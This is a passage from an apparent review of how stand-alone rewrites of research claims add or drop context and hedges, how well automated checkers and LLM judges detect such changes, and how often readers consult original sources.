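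Gunjal and Durrett also tested how often excess detail could hide which part of a claim is wrong. They had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite 812 claims from ChatGPT answers to stand alone, using two prompts, one stricter about adding information. For each rewrite that contained at least two separate facts, a model wrote an article meant to support every fact in the original answer except one of the added ones.

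For example, one rewrite turned "The album was released in 2018" into a claim about the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area". The article for this claim would confirm the release year without mentioning that the album was a compilation. A checker then compared both versions with the article. If it accepted the original but rejected the rewrite, the added detail had caused it to reject a claim whose main point the article confirmed.

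This happened for 3.9% of all claims with the stricter prompt and 13.4% with the looser one. But some of the additions were necessary. For example, a claim that all taxes are due by April 15 needs the words "In the US" before anyone can check it. After reading the flagged cases, Gunjal and Durrett judged that the rewriter had added too much in 1.7% of all claims with the stricter prompt and 9.6% with the looser one.

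Those rates are low for a single claim, but a long text contains many claims. Gunjal and Durrett give a rough average of 6%. At that rate, a text with 15 claims would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one such case, if the cases were independent.

The test for excess detail counted an added fact only if the same ChatGPT answer also contained that fact as a separate claim. It would have missed details from another document or from the model's memory, which are the additions that cause the most trouble in rewrites of research.

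### Which part does the verdict cover?

A verdict of "not supported" on the drug X rewrite could mean that the drug failed or that the treatment lasted 10 weeks instead of 12. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) traces the difficulty to a conflict between two steps that many fact-checking systems combine. One step splits a text into atomic claims, and the other adds facts back to each claim so that it can stand alone.

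They illustrate this with the sentence "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." Splitting it produces the atomic claim "He was a director." Adding context can turn this into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director." The checker must then decide whether Tarantino was directing in the 1930s, as well as whether he was a director, which is all the atomic claim required.

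A wrong addition can also make a checker reject a true claim. One biography included the claim that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career. The rewrite added "also known as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui", a different wrestler's name. The checker accepted the short claim and rejected the rewrite.

Wanner and colleagues' solution is to have the checker judge only the short claim, using the rewrite as background. With this method, the checker accepted the claim about Fuerza Guerrera. That is the right result for scoring the facts in the original biography, because the rewriter's mistake shouldn't count against the biography. It would be the wrong result for a research tool that displays the rewrite, because readers would see a false name marked as approved.

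The share of claims that a checker accepts depends heavily on the method. Wanner and colleagues measured this share on a fixed set of biographies from 12 language models, varying only how they split the text, added context and ran the check.

| Preparation of the claims | Checker sees the claim alone | Checker also sees context |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | 33.0% | 41.5% |
| Split, then add context | 46.0% | 46.4% |
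| Add context, then split | 44.6% | 61.5% |
| Split and add context in one step | 47.7% | 51.6% |

Scores for the same biographies range from 33% to about 62%. Adding context can make the same fact appear in several claims, but this repetition explains little of the range. When Wanner and colleagues removed duplicates, the scores still ranged from about 32% to 59%. The checker was a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, small even for 2024, and a stronger one might give steadier results. The comparison doesn't establish which score is closest to the truth, but it does show that nobody can interpret a statement such as "60% of the claims are supported" without knowing how the claims were prepared.

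Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) found an even wider range of scores in a later test on medical text, from 32% to 95%. In *MedScore*, they scored 300 chatbot answers to patients' questions, using several ways of splitting the text and several sources to check it against. They also tried Wanner and colleagues' joint method for splitting the text and adding context, and judged most of the resulting claims invalid.

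In one of their examples, an addition brings in a new claim. According to the answer, the doctor had stressed the importance of keeping the wrist raised, "as you've been doing". In the rewrite, the patient had been keeping it raised "as instructed by your doctor". The answer doesn't mention any earlier instruction, so a checker would have to reject the rewrite or overlook the addition.

A more recent approach, in *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), stores the core of a claim with each qualifier attached and checks the parts separately. For the population of France, the core is the figure of 64.5 million, and the qualifiers are the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. If the year is wrong, the checker marks the year as wrong and still gives credit for the rest. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, the average error of its scores against human judgements was roughly 4 to 10% smaller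 than that of an older method that kept the qualifiers inside the claim.

Partial credit works well for measuring a model's accuracy, but it could mislead someone who reads a single sentence. If the drug X rewrite gets only the dose wrong, it can still score high, and a doctor who trusts the score could prescribe the wrong dose. Marking the dose as wrong would help the doctor more than giving the sentence a score.

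Splitting a claim also helps only if the checker has suitable evidence for each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested this on three datasets. On one, splitting raised the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.06 when each part came with its own evidence. When every part came with the evidence for the whole claim, the gain nearly disappeared, and the same procedure lowered the score by about 0.07 on another dataset and slightly on a set of claims about COVID-19. For the drug X rewrite, the checker would therefore need the methods section for the duration and the results for the number of adults, rather than the whole paper for each of the six parts.

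### Claims with too little context

Still, shorter claims are not always easier to judge. In the biographies Wanner and colleagues used, adding context changed about 19% of the checker's verdicts, mostly from rejection to acceptance. In nearly half of the newly accepted claims, a name had replaced a pronoun. For example, the checker rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same claim when it named Susan Sarandon.

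Missing context can also make a false claim look true. Gunjal and Durrett tested this with 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, such as a swimmer and a footballer both called Dick Hanley. The checker received pages about all the people with that name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the page about the right person.

| Version of the claim | Correct verdicts | Average length in words |
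|---|---|---|
| Short claim, no added context | 68.7% | 7.6 |
| Context added with a strict prompt | 73.4% | 9.9 |
| Context added by Gunjal and Durrett's method | 74.7% | 15.0 |
| Context added with a loose prompt | 76.2% | 15.6 |

Every method of adding context improved on the short claims. The checker found support on several people's pages for 16.2% of the short claims, when it should have relied on one person's page. Added context reduced this to between 7.9% and 12.0%. But the share of true claims it found no support for rose from 1.8% to between 2.8% and 4.8%, as we would expect if each extra detail leaves fewer documents that support the claim. The gain was larger than the loss here, but Gunjal and Durrett chose the dataset for its ambiguous names, which make context unusually valuable.

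Even a method designed to add the right amount of context often added too much or too little. Gunjal and Durrett read 25 rewrites from each system and judged 52% of their own method's rewrites minimal, 24% too long and 24% still ambiguous. The strict prompt never added too much in this sample, but it left 76% of the claims ambiguous.

Scientific claims have this problem too, and the missing context is more often a condition than a name. *SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) checked claims against 500,000 research abstracts. People had rewritten the claims from citation sentences, so they resemble stand-alone rewrites. Annotators examined 206 pairs of claims and abstracts and found that 44% didn't match in scope. The abstract was narrower than the claim in 53 pairs, broader in 18, and about something closely related in 20.

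One claim was that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals, but the supporting abstract covered only survival among women with gynecological cancer. Accepting the claim would overstate the evidence, while rejecting it would ignore a relevant finding, so the annotators added "gynecological cancer" to the claim. Of the 81 claims with evidence from at least two abstracts, Wadden and colleagues found that 16 had evidence both for and against them, often because of a mismatch in scope.

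*BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two claims that seem to contradict each other. Both are about the cutoff of 2 mg per litre that laboratories use to decide whether bacteria are susceptible to the antibiotic colistin. According to one claim, the cutoff correctly identifies susceptible bacteria, while according to the other, it misclassifies 30% of resistant samples. But the first claim is about intensive care units in Greece and the second is about a surveillance study in Thailand. The strains and laboratory tests may differ between the two settings, so both claims could be right. Someone who saw the claims without their settings would probably conclude that one study was wrong.

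Similar problems arise within a single paper. *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (2025) describes a benchmark whose claims about scientific tables were rewritten over several rounds because a table can report several measures under different experimental conditions. A claim such as "Material A is stronger" could be true for one column and false for another.

### Checking against the world and checking against one paper

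Both sets of findings can be right because they concern different kinds of checking. Someone who checks a claim against the scientific literature doesn't know in advance which documents matter. They need the drug's name to search, and the patient group and duration to tell which trials are relevant. Without that context, they may find the wrong evidence or misread what they find. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* illustrates this with "John Smith supports government regulations", a claim that looks complete but seems false if Smith opposes regulation in another field.

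Someone who checks a rewrite against its own paper can see from the snippet's position what "it" and "this group" refer to, so they don't need the added details to find the evidence. They also have to confirm those details, each of which may be in a different part of the paper. A link from the rewrite to the original sentence would show where the finding is, but not where the six added details are.

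A verbatim snippet can also be misread. Its reader has to work out what "this group" means and may assume the wrong patients without anyone else seeing the mistake. A rewrite puts the interpretation in writing, where someone else can correct it, but this is an improvement only if someone makes the effort to check it against the source.

Huang and colleagues got very different results when they checked claims against their source and against medical literature. They used doctors' replies to patients on a public forum, which a language model had rewritten in plainer and more sympathetic language. When they split the rewrites into claims with their own method, a checker found that the original replies supported 93% of the claims, while passages from medical literature supported only 63%. Much of the difference reflects failed searches, since they report that the checker rejected true claims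 mainly because it lacked relevant passages. The checker also made the opposite error, accepting vague claims because many documents seemed relevant to them.

The 93% measures faithfulness, somewhat generously, because it includes statements such as "I spoke to your doctor" that match the reply but contain no medical information. The 63% is closer to a measure of truth, but it also depends on how well the search worked. Because the two figures aren't interchangeable, a research tool that reports one number for "verified claims" should make clear which kind of checking it did.

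Even for checking a claim against the literature, more detail helps only up to a point. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?*, Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2024) had two annotators search PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for evidence on 1,448 medical claims from tweets. The annotators first searched for the medical terms in each claim, and changed the search if it failed. They found no evidence for 30.9% of the claims.

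Wührl and colleagues then examined 50 claims for which a changed search had succeeded. The most common change was replacing an informal term with a standard one. In 11 cases the annotators had made a term more general, such as by shortening "Vit C 500mg" to "Vitamin C", and in 8 they had made it more specific, such as by adding "Covid" to "delta". Dropping the dose brings up more studies of vitamin C, some of which will have tested other amounts. That may be acceptable to someone who wants to know whether the vitamin works at all, but not for checking a rewrite against a trial of 500 mg, because the dose is part of what the trial found.

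## Can an automated checker catch the changes?

Automated checkers catch some changes, but a checker that spots invented content can still miss a lost hedge. Removing a hedge barely changes a similarity score. Language models do better, but many approve altered claims unless they are explicitly told that certainty matters. Even recent models often make mistakes when they check claims against full papers.

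### How the main kinds of checker work

The simplest checkers count shared words. Suppose a rewrite drops "may have" from "20 mg of drug X may have reduced relapse among 84 adults with mild disease treated for 12 weeks". One common score doubles the number of shared words and divides by the combined length of both texts. The source has 19 words and the rewrite has 17, all of them shared, so the score is 2 × 17 ÷ (19 + 17), or 0.94 out of 1. A faithful rewrite can score much lower. "In 84 mildly ill adults, taking 20 mg of drug X for 12 weeks possibly lowered the relapse rate" keeps the hedge and every detail, but it shares only 11 words with the source and scores 0.58.

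Embeddings reduce the penalty for synonyms, because "reduced" and "lowered" have similar representations. Each text's embedding is a list of numbers, which a program can treat as an arrow. To compare two texts, the program takes the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way. But each arrow represents a whole sentence, so removing two words out of 19 can't change its direction much. In the simplest version, where every word has its own direction, dropping "may have" leaves a cosine of 17 ÷ √(17 × 19), or about 0.95. Modern embeddings are more refined, but they still largely reflect a text's topic, which is drug X's effect on relapse with or without the hedge.

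An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. This can catch a lost hedge, since "reduced relapse" doesn't follow from "may have reduced relapse". However, most checkers test only whether the rewrite follows from the source. A rewrite that drops a condition and becomes weaker will pass, although it doesn't meet the definition of a stand-alone rewrite. To catch it, the checker would also have to test whether the source follows from the rewrite.

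Many of these models can't read a whole paper at once. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, describe a common workaround. A program finds the source sentences most similar to the claim, adds the neighbouring sentences to make short passages, scores the claim against each passage, and keeps the best result:

score(claim) = the highest value of M(claim, passage) among the retrieved passages,

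where M is the checker. This works when one passage contains everything in the claim. The drug X rewrite takes its dose from the methods section and its number of adults from a table, so no single passage may support all of it, and a faithful rewrite can score badly. The size of the passages matters as well. For the same set of answers about computer science papers, the average score from one checker, AlignScore, rose from 0.15 to 0.27 when the passages grew from one sentence to five.

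A language model used as a judge receives the source, the rewrite and instructions, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. It can handle long texts, and a developer can tell it what counts as a change. But its verdicts can depend on irrelevant details, such as the order in which it sees the evidence. In *SciTrue*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 which of two pieces of evidence supported a claim. It was right 97% of the time when the correct evidence came first and 82% when it came second. Belem and colleagues ran their certainty judge in both orders, which protects against this bias.

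### A contest with misleadingly high scores

The 2025 SimpleText contest tested several kinds of checker on the same sentences, which earlier entrants' models had written to simplify research abstracts. *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* (Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) shows that some models had added obvious nonsense. One simplified abstract about enlarging images says the methods are designed to help "people with mental health problems".

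The usual quality score, which compares a simplification's words with a human-written version, barely registers such additions. Two runs from one team scored 42.98 and 42.92, although the organisers found extra content in about 2% of one run's outputs and 81% of the other's. (One run simplified single sentences and the other whole abstracts, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.)

One task was to flag sentences with content that didn't come from the source. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (Marturi and Elwazzan, 2025) reported separate results for three kinds of checker on 3,379 sentences. The last row shows the score a program would get by flagging every sentence.

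| Checker | Share of "spurious" sentences it flagged | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labelled sentences | 98% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 76% | 94% |
| Entailment model | 31% | 92% |
| Flag everything | 100% | 90% |

The classifier had no access to the source, and its apparently easy win could come from flagging nearly every sentence, since about 90% of them were labeled "spurious". Flagging every sentence would give an F1 score of about 0.95, compared with 0.99 for the best entry in the contest.

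The labels are a bigger problem, because the organisers counted a sentence as spurious if more than 10% of its words had no match in the source. This rule labels faithful rewordings as spurious and misses sentences whose only change is a lost "may". The entailment model may have flagged so few sentences partly because many of those labelled spurious did follow from the abstract. The task is therefore weak evidence of whether a checker can detect altered claims.

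A second task used human labels, and the scores were far lower. Annotators marked 14 types of problem in 2,659 simplified sentences, and the organisers combined the types into four groups. The best F1 score was 0.76 for recognising a sentence with no problems, 0.30 for the group covering hallucinations and changes of topic, and 0.37 for the group covering overgeneralization and lost content. Arampatzis and Arampatzis (2025), in *DUTH at CLEF 2025 SimpleText Track*, trained classifiers on embeddings of the original and simplified sentences. Their basic logistic regression model scored zero on all four groups in the organisers' results, though this may be partly because some problems were rare.

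The training data contained errors that programs had planted in good simplifications, while the test sentences contained errors that models had made. Vendeville and colleagues suggest that this difference lowered the scores. It also means that a checker that does well on planted errors may do worse on the ones models make.

### One altered word in 80 passages

Kaliutau used planted errors to test whether judges notice small changes in a text's claims. Kaliutau started with 80 short passages from a public collection of texts by language models and changed one word or phrase in each. Forty changes affected modality, such as "may" becoming "will"; 29 affected frequency or quantity, such as "some streams" becoming "all streams"; and 11 affected precision, such as "roughly" becoming "exactly".

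Each altered passage had two versions. The first left the other sentences unchanged. For the second, Gemma 4 31B reworded the other sentences and copied the altered one exactly. Four models judged whether each version preserved the meaning of the original. They judged the reworded passages twice, once with basic instructions and once with a checklist. The checklist covered factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility and necessity, frequency, scope and causation. It also required judges to reject any passage that added or dropped a claim or changed how certain a claim was, even if the overall message was the same.

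All the altered passages should have failed. The table shows how many each model approved, out of the usable responses.

| Judge | Change alone | Change inside a reworded passage | Same reworded passage, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

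Among passages with a usable response in both conditions, rewording raised false approvals by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. The checklist cut false approvals by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM. No judge approved a change shown on its own and then rejected it in the reworded passage. These differences are much too large to be due to chance.

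Some judges approved a passage even though their explanations mentioned the change. One passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the altered version replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek rejected the altered version when this was the only change. When the surrounding sentences also differed, it approved the passage, with the explanation that the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift does not alter overall meaning". With the checklist, it rejected the same text and cited the change in frequency.

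In 26 of the 166 false approvals of reworded passages, the judge's explanation contained both the original qualifier and its replacement. This is only a rough sign that the judge detected the change, but it suggests that false approvals have at least two causes. A judge may miss the altered word, or it may detect the change but treat it as unimportant. The checklist helps with the second problem by setting a stricter standard, so its success doesn't show that the judges detected more of the changes.

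Judges with the checklist could also have scored well by rejecting many passages for reasons unrelated to the planted changes, since 20 of the 24 reworded passages that Kaliutau reviewed may have changed in other ways too. The test included no complete rewordings that preserved the meaning, so a judge that rejected every reworded passage would have had a perfect score. Judges were supposed to approve only copies of the original with a heading added. GLM rejected 8 of 77 of these copies with the checklist and 4 of 78 without it.

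The study has other limits. Kaliutau worked alone, and a single annotator selected the changes. One model did all the rewording, the judges were fairly small or inexpensive models, and none of the passages came from a research paper. Of 960 planned responses, 36 were missing or unusable. No answers in their place could have reversed any result, but only three of the eight comparisons met all the standards for completeness and control results that Kaliutau had set in advance.

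A stand-alone rewrite changes less of the text than Gemma did, so the column for isolated changes may be the better guide. In that column, the judges' false approval rates ranged from 0% to 45%, so the choice of model is very important. But a stand-alone rewrite also adds details, which could distract a judge as rewording does.

### Rewording that shouldn't affect the verdict

A useful checker also has to accept good rewrites. Mujahid and colleagues tested this with summaries of stories, legal judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o edited the summaries in seven ways that were supposed to keep them accurate, such as paraphrasing them or replacing words with synonyms. Six checkers scored the summaries before and after the edits. Paraphrasing the legal summaries lowered their average AlignScore from 0.52 to 0.38, and their average score on SummaC-Conv, an entailment-based checker, from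 0.33 to 0.21.

Scores for the scientific texts were steadier. Paraphrasing, simplifying, shortening and changing vocabulary moved the averages by no more than 0.04. Mujahid and colleagues suggest this is because these texts drew on several papers, which often repeat the same evidence. Scores may therefore vary more when a checker has only one paper.

The largest drops came when GPT-4o introduced negations that were supposed to be logically equivalent to the original. On scientific texts, the average score from MiniCheck, a checker built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, fell from 0.32 to 0.19, and the average from UniEval, which turns the check into questions, fell from 0.73 to 0.32. Some of the lower scores were probably correct, although Mujahid and colleagues read the drops as a failure to follow logic. No person checked the edits, and the one they give as an example appears to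 contradict the original. The original says that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the edited version says that they "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics". An automatic check marked 54% of the sentences in the negated scientific texts as contradicting the original, against less than 3% for every other edit.

Tone can also influence a checker. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* by Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), 11 open models checked claims against tables and figures, before and after another model reworded the claims. Accuracy rarely changed much, but across ten judgments of each claim, a more cautious tone raised the share of "supported" verdicts in all 11 models. For claims that the evidence refuted, the share rose by 2 to 9 percentage points. Inserting a single cautious word raised it by 1 to 4 points.

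Part of this effect is reasonable, because "approximately 46.6%" is easier to support than "46.6%". But the effect persisted after Wu and colleagues excluded rewrites that put hedges before numbers or comparisons. A checker that tests only for support may therefore favour vague rewrites, including ones that are much weaker than the source.

People don't fully agree on whether a rewrite keeps a claim's meaning either. Four of the researchers judged whether 282 rewrites still matched the original claims, and they accepted 81.8%. Their agreement on individual claims was low by one measure (a kappa of 0.25, where 1 is perfect) and substantial by another that is less affected when most answers are the same (0.71). They agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon but often disagreed about which rewrites contained them.

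### Checking claims against full papers

Checking a rewrite against its snippet is easier than finding the passages that support its added details, which is still hard. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) introduces a tool that uses GPT-5.6-terra to check whether cited papers support the sentences that cite them. The tool's top three passages included the right one for 98% of claims when it searched abstracts, but for only 68% when it searched full papers.

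Even with the right passage, the tool's verdicts were often wrong. Its accuracy was 91% on SciFact, a set of claims checked against abstracts, and 72% on a set of biomedical citations that included subtler errors. For both figures, Mocan and colleagues counted "partially supported" as "supported". When they counted it as "not enough information" instead, accuracy on the biomedical set fell to 32%. "Partially supported" is the natural verdict for a stand-alone rewrite with one wrong detail, so a tool that accepts claims with that verdict would let the error through.

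In a trial on eight manuscripts with 145 sentence-reference pairs, RefVerifier's verdict matched the annotator's 71% of the time. Most of the mismatched verdicts were too cautious, with 25 of 118 supported claims rated only partially supported. In a separate test, the tool retrieved only 57.6% of cited papers, and 35% in biomedicine, so many details borrowed from a cited paper would remain unchecked. It also rewrites sentences with unclear pronouns before checking them, so a mistake in that rewrite could affect the verdict.

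Other tests on full papers also gave poor results. In *ScholarStack* (2026), a model judged 80 pairs of claims and papers, and was correct on 37 with the full text and 41 with a condensed version. The difference is too small to mean much, but the condensed version used about a quarter of the text. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) reports that, across earlier benchmarks, the task gets harder as the evidence moves from abstracts to scattered passages.

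Some much higher scores depend on information that a real tool wouldn't have. Bao and colleagues entered a contest that paired each claim with a genuine table or figure and an altered copy, presented as separate items. Judging each item alone, Claude Fable 5 got both verdicts right for 74.4% of the pairs. When a program used the fact that exactly one item in each pair supported the claim, the score rose to about 96%, and it reached 98% on the official test. A tool that has one rewrite and one paper has no such pair to compare, so 74.4% is the more relevant figure.

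That figure also needs careful reading because some alterations were impossible to detect. For example, a chart can look perfectly consistent after two labels in its legend are swapped. Bao and colleagues found that such swaps and faulty labels explained most of the errors that remained after pairing. It is more worrying that the errors leaned towards accepting claims. When a combination of three models gave both items in a pair the same verdict, it chose "supported" for 65 pairs and "refuted" for 31.

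### Missed changes and rejected rewrites

A stricter checker usually misses fewer changes but rejects more good rewrites. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rewrites alter their claims. If a checker catches 80 of them and wrongly rejects 10% of the good rewrites, it rejects 90 good ones, and more than half of its rejections are mistakes. A stricter version that catches 95 altered rewrites but wrongly rejects 30% of the good ones would catch 15 more bad rewrites but also reject 180 more good ones.

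*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) measured how often models wrongly flagged valid legal citations and how often they missed bad ones. The hard cases cited the right court decision but the wrong passage in it, much as a rewrite might take details from the wrong trial in the right paper. Models often accepted a passage because it was on the same topic. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 4.1% and 5.4% of valid citations on two test sets, the lowest rates of any model, but it caught fewer of the hard errors than two smaller Claude models. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of the hard errors on one set, up from 48.5%, and 82.0% on the other, up from 64.0%.

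How strict a checker should be depends on what happens after it rejects a rewrite. If a research tool shows the original snippet instead, rejecting a good rewrite only makes reading less convenient. Approving a bad one shows the reader a false claim, which is a good reason to prefer a strict checker. However, a strict checker is most likely to reject rewrites that include details from several parts of a paper, and these are often rewrites of the snippets that readers most need help with.

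### When the writer and the checker share a blind spot

If a model drops "may" because it treats the word as a matter of style, the same model may overlook the loss when it checks the rewrite. Tests with planted errors can hide this problem. Suppose a model alters 10% of claims, and a checker misses 20% of planted errors. If the checker misses the model's own errors at the same rate, 2% of all claims will be altered and approved. If it shares the model's weaknesses and misses 80% of those errors, the share will be 8%, but its test score will be the same.

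Kaliutau's results fit this worry but don't prove it. Gemma wrote the reworded passages and also judged them. It approved 61 of 77, and none of its 61 explanations contained both the original qualifier and its replacement. With the checklist, it still approved 19, while no other judge approved more than one. But Gemma also approved 34 of 76 isolated changes, which it hadn't written, so it may be a weak judge. Without the checklist, DeepSeek approved nearly as many reworded passages as Gemma, though it hadn't written any.

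It is sensible to check rewrites with a different model from the one that wrote them, as Wu and colleagues did when they repeated part of their experiment with Gemma as the rewriter. But models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 20% of altered claims will together miss only 4% if their errors are unrelated, but still 20% if they miss the same claims.

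Bao and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they combined models. Adding GPT-5.5 to their system raised its score from 93.5% to 95.6%, but then adding Claude Fable 5, the strongest single model they tested, raised it only to 96.2%. They attribute the smaller gain partly to the models making increasingly similar errors, though a system already above 95% also has little room to improve.

If the rewriting model and the checker miss the same kinds of error, generating new rewrites until the checker approves one can make the problem worse, because this filters out only the errors that the checker can detect.

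## Do readers go back to the source, and what helps them do it?

A reader who opens the paper can catch a change that an automated checker missed. But people seem to open fewer sources when they have an AI summary, and researchers who become more suspicious of a model's text don't necessarily edit it more. Display aids can help a lot when readers are trying to check something. In one small study, links between a summary and its source raised the share of correct answers about faulty summaries from 12.5% to 70%. Nobody appears to have counted how often researchers open a paper after reading a stand-alone rewrite of one of its sentences, so the best evidence comes from studies of search results, AI answers and medical notes.

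### How often people open the source

*First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of product reviews, cites earlier work on search engines that found people who saw an AI summary were more likely to skip the links that followed. *Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms*, a randomised field experiment, found that summaries recapping the facts of a video reduced its views. Some people may have skipped the source because the summary gave them all the facts they wanted. A stand-alone rewrite also gives readers a reason to stop there, and Newman and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that such rewrites may discourage people from looking for the original.

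People's accounts of their habits are a poor guide to what they do. *First Impressions* reports a preregistered experiment in which 278 people said they preferred the underlying reviews but underestimated how much the AI summary had influenced them. Developers who want to know whether users check sources should therefore look at click records before running a survey.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested *PaperTrail*, the interface that matches claims in a model's answer with claims in papers, and recorded what researchers did as well as what they said. They had 26 scientists and engineers at NASA edit two drafts of about 300 words, both written by Gemini. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against possible criticism from reviewers. Participants could question a model about the papers while they edited. They used PaperTrail for one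 draft and ordinary source links for the other. With the ordinary links, they could click a highlighted sentence in an answer to see the original passage.

| Average per participant | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Share of the draft left unchanged (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in their edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
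| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Clicks on source features | 8.26 | 12.47 | No |

Participants trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, but they kept about three quarters of the model's draft whichever interface they used. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a complicated interface in about 20 minutes may have left participants little attention for editing.

The share left unchanged is a crude measure of checking, though. It equals

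1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version),

after a program has removed common words such as "the". Putting back a missing "may" would lower it by less than 0.01, while rewriting a correct paragraph for style would lower it a lot. A researcher who checked every claim and found no errors would have a score of 1, the same as someone who checked nothing.

The drop in trust is also hard to interpret because participants rated the model as a whole. When an answer left out a relevant claim from the papers, PaperTrail showed that claim in red, and a short answer has to leave some out. People may have become warier of both good and bad answers.

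The click counts probably overstate normal use, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 participants, some for rushing through the tasks without using the source features. Clicks also varied widely among the remaining 26, with a standard deviation of about 15 for PaperTrail, larger than the average.

Students opened far more sources when they were asked to review evidence and the interface made it easy. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Gradients*, gave 15 doctoral, medical and master's students ten minutes to review the evidence for one claim in an AI answer, as if they were about to explain it to a colleague. The interface listed excerpts that supported or contradicted the claim and opened each paper at the right passage. Participants opened a median of 20 excerpts in their source papers, about one every 30 seconds. Nine opened excerpts in quick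 succession and looked at each only briefly.

For a second claim, the same students received an AI answer with ordinary citations and a chatbot loaded with the cited papers. Nearly all ignored the citation links in the answer and went straight to the chatbot, although they did click on citations in its replies. An ordinary link doesn't show what evidence the source contains, which may be why even students told to review the evidence skipped it.

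Readers who stop at a summary may also learn less. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about topics such as gardening and health from chatbot summaries or through web search. According to Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources*, people who used the summaries learned faster but had shallower knowledge and gave fewer concrete facts afterwards. One proposed reason, described in PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, is that a summary leaves readers with less work to do. A one-sentence rewrite replaces much less reading than a chatbot summary, so its effect on learning is probably smaller.

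### How often authors misstate the papers they cite

Human authors' error rates are a useful baseline because anyone who cites a paper has a good reason to open it first. In *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical articles with the works they cited. Based on 32,074 checked quotations or references, they estimate that 16.9% were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0%). They put major errors, in which the statement didn't match the cited claim at all, at 8.0% of the total and minor errors at 7.8%. They found no improvement over the last decade, though error rates were somewhat lower in journals with a higher impact factor.

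The individual studies disagreed widely, so one in six is a rough average. The rate also depends on what researchers count. If an article cites a trial for three statements and gets one wrong, the error rate is a third when counting statements but 100% when counting references. Earlier reviews had put the rate at 20 to 25%. Mogull (2017) re-examined them because the studies they drew on used such different methods.

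We can't tell from an error rate whether authors skipped the source or misread it. Some evidently relied on a later paper's account, since Baethge and Jergas include a separate category for citing a source that only refers to the original study. The widely misused 1980 letter on addiction among hospital patients shows how far a claim can spread this way. A research tool that displays stand-alone rewrites could make it easier to skip the source, because authors would already have a complete sentence to quote.

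Misquotation also affects citation explorers. If a snippet misstates the paper it cites, a faithful rewrite will repeat the error, and a checker that compares the rewrite only with the citing paper will approve it. Readers would have to open the cited paper as well to find the error.

Authors who cite papers that don't exist can't have opened them. An audit led by Maxim Topaz screened 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 fake citations among 97.1 million references, and that the rate had risen more than 12-fold since 2023. Fake citations made up about one reference in 24,000, so misquoting a real paper is far more common. The audit's researchers recommend that publishers check references automatically before peer review, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers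 rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. This check would confirm that a cited paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it.

### When the reader already knows the paper

A faulty rewrite may mislead even someone who has read the original paper, because later information can change what people remember. In September 2026, Sim, Eiger and Kohno reported that misleading summaries of a video altered what viewers remembered of it. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American experiment in which a misleading summary raised the number of false memories only slightly, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. A chatbot that slipped small errors into a conversation had the largest effect, and people who used it also remembered less correct information.

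Neither experiment tested stand-alone rewrites of research papers. Researchers may remember a paper in their own field better than a viewer remembers an unfamiliar video, and they may have notes. But they return to papers months after reading them, and many details in a rewrite are easy to confuse. Someone who vaguely remembers that the drug X trial lasted "a few months" won't object if a rewrite gives 24 weeks instead of 12.

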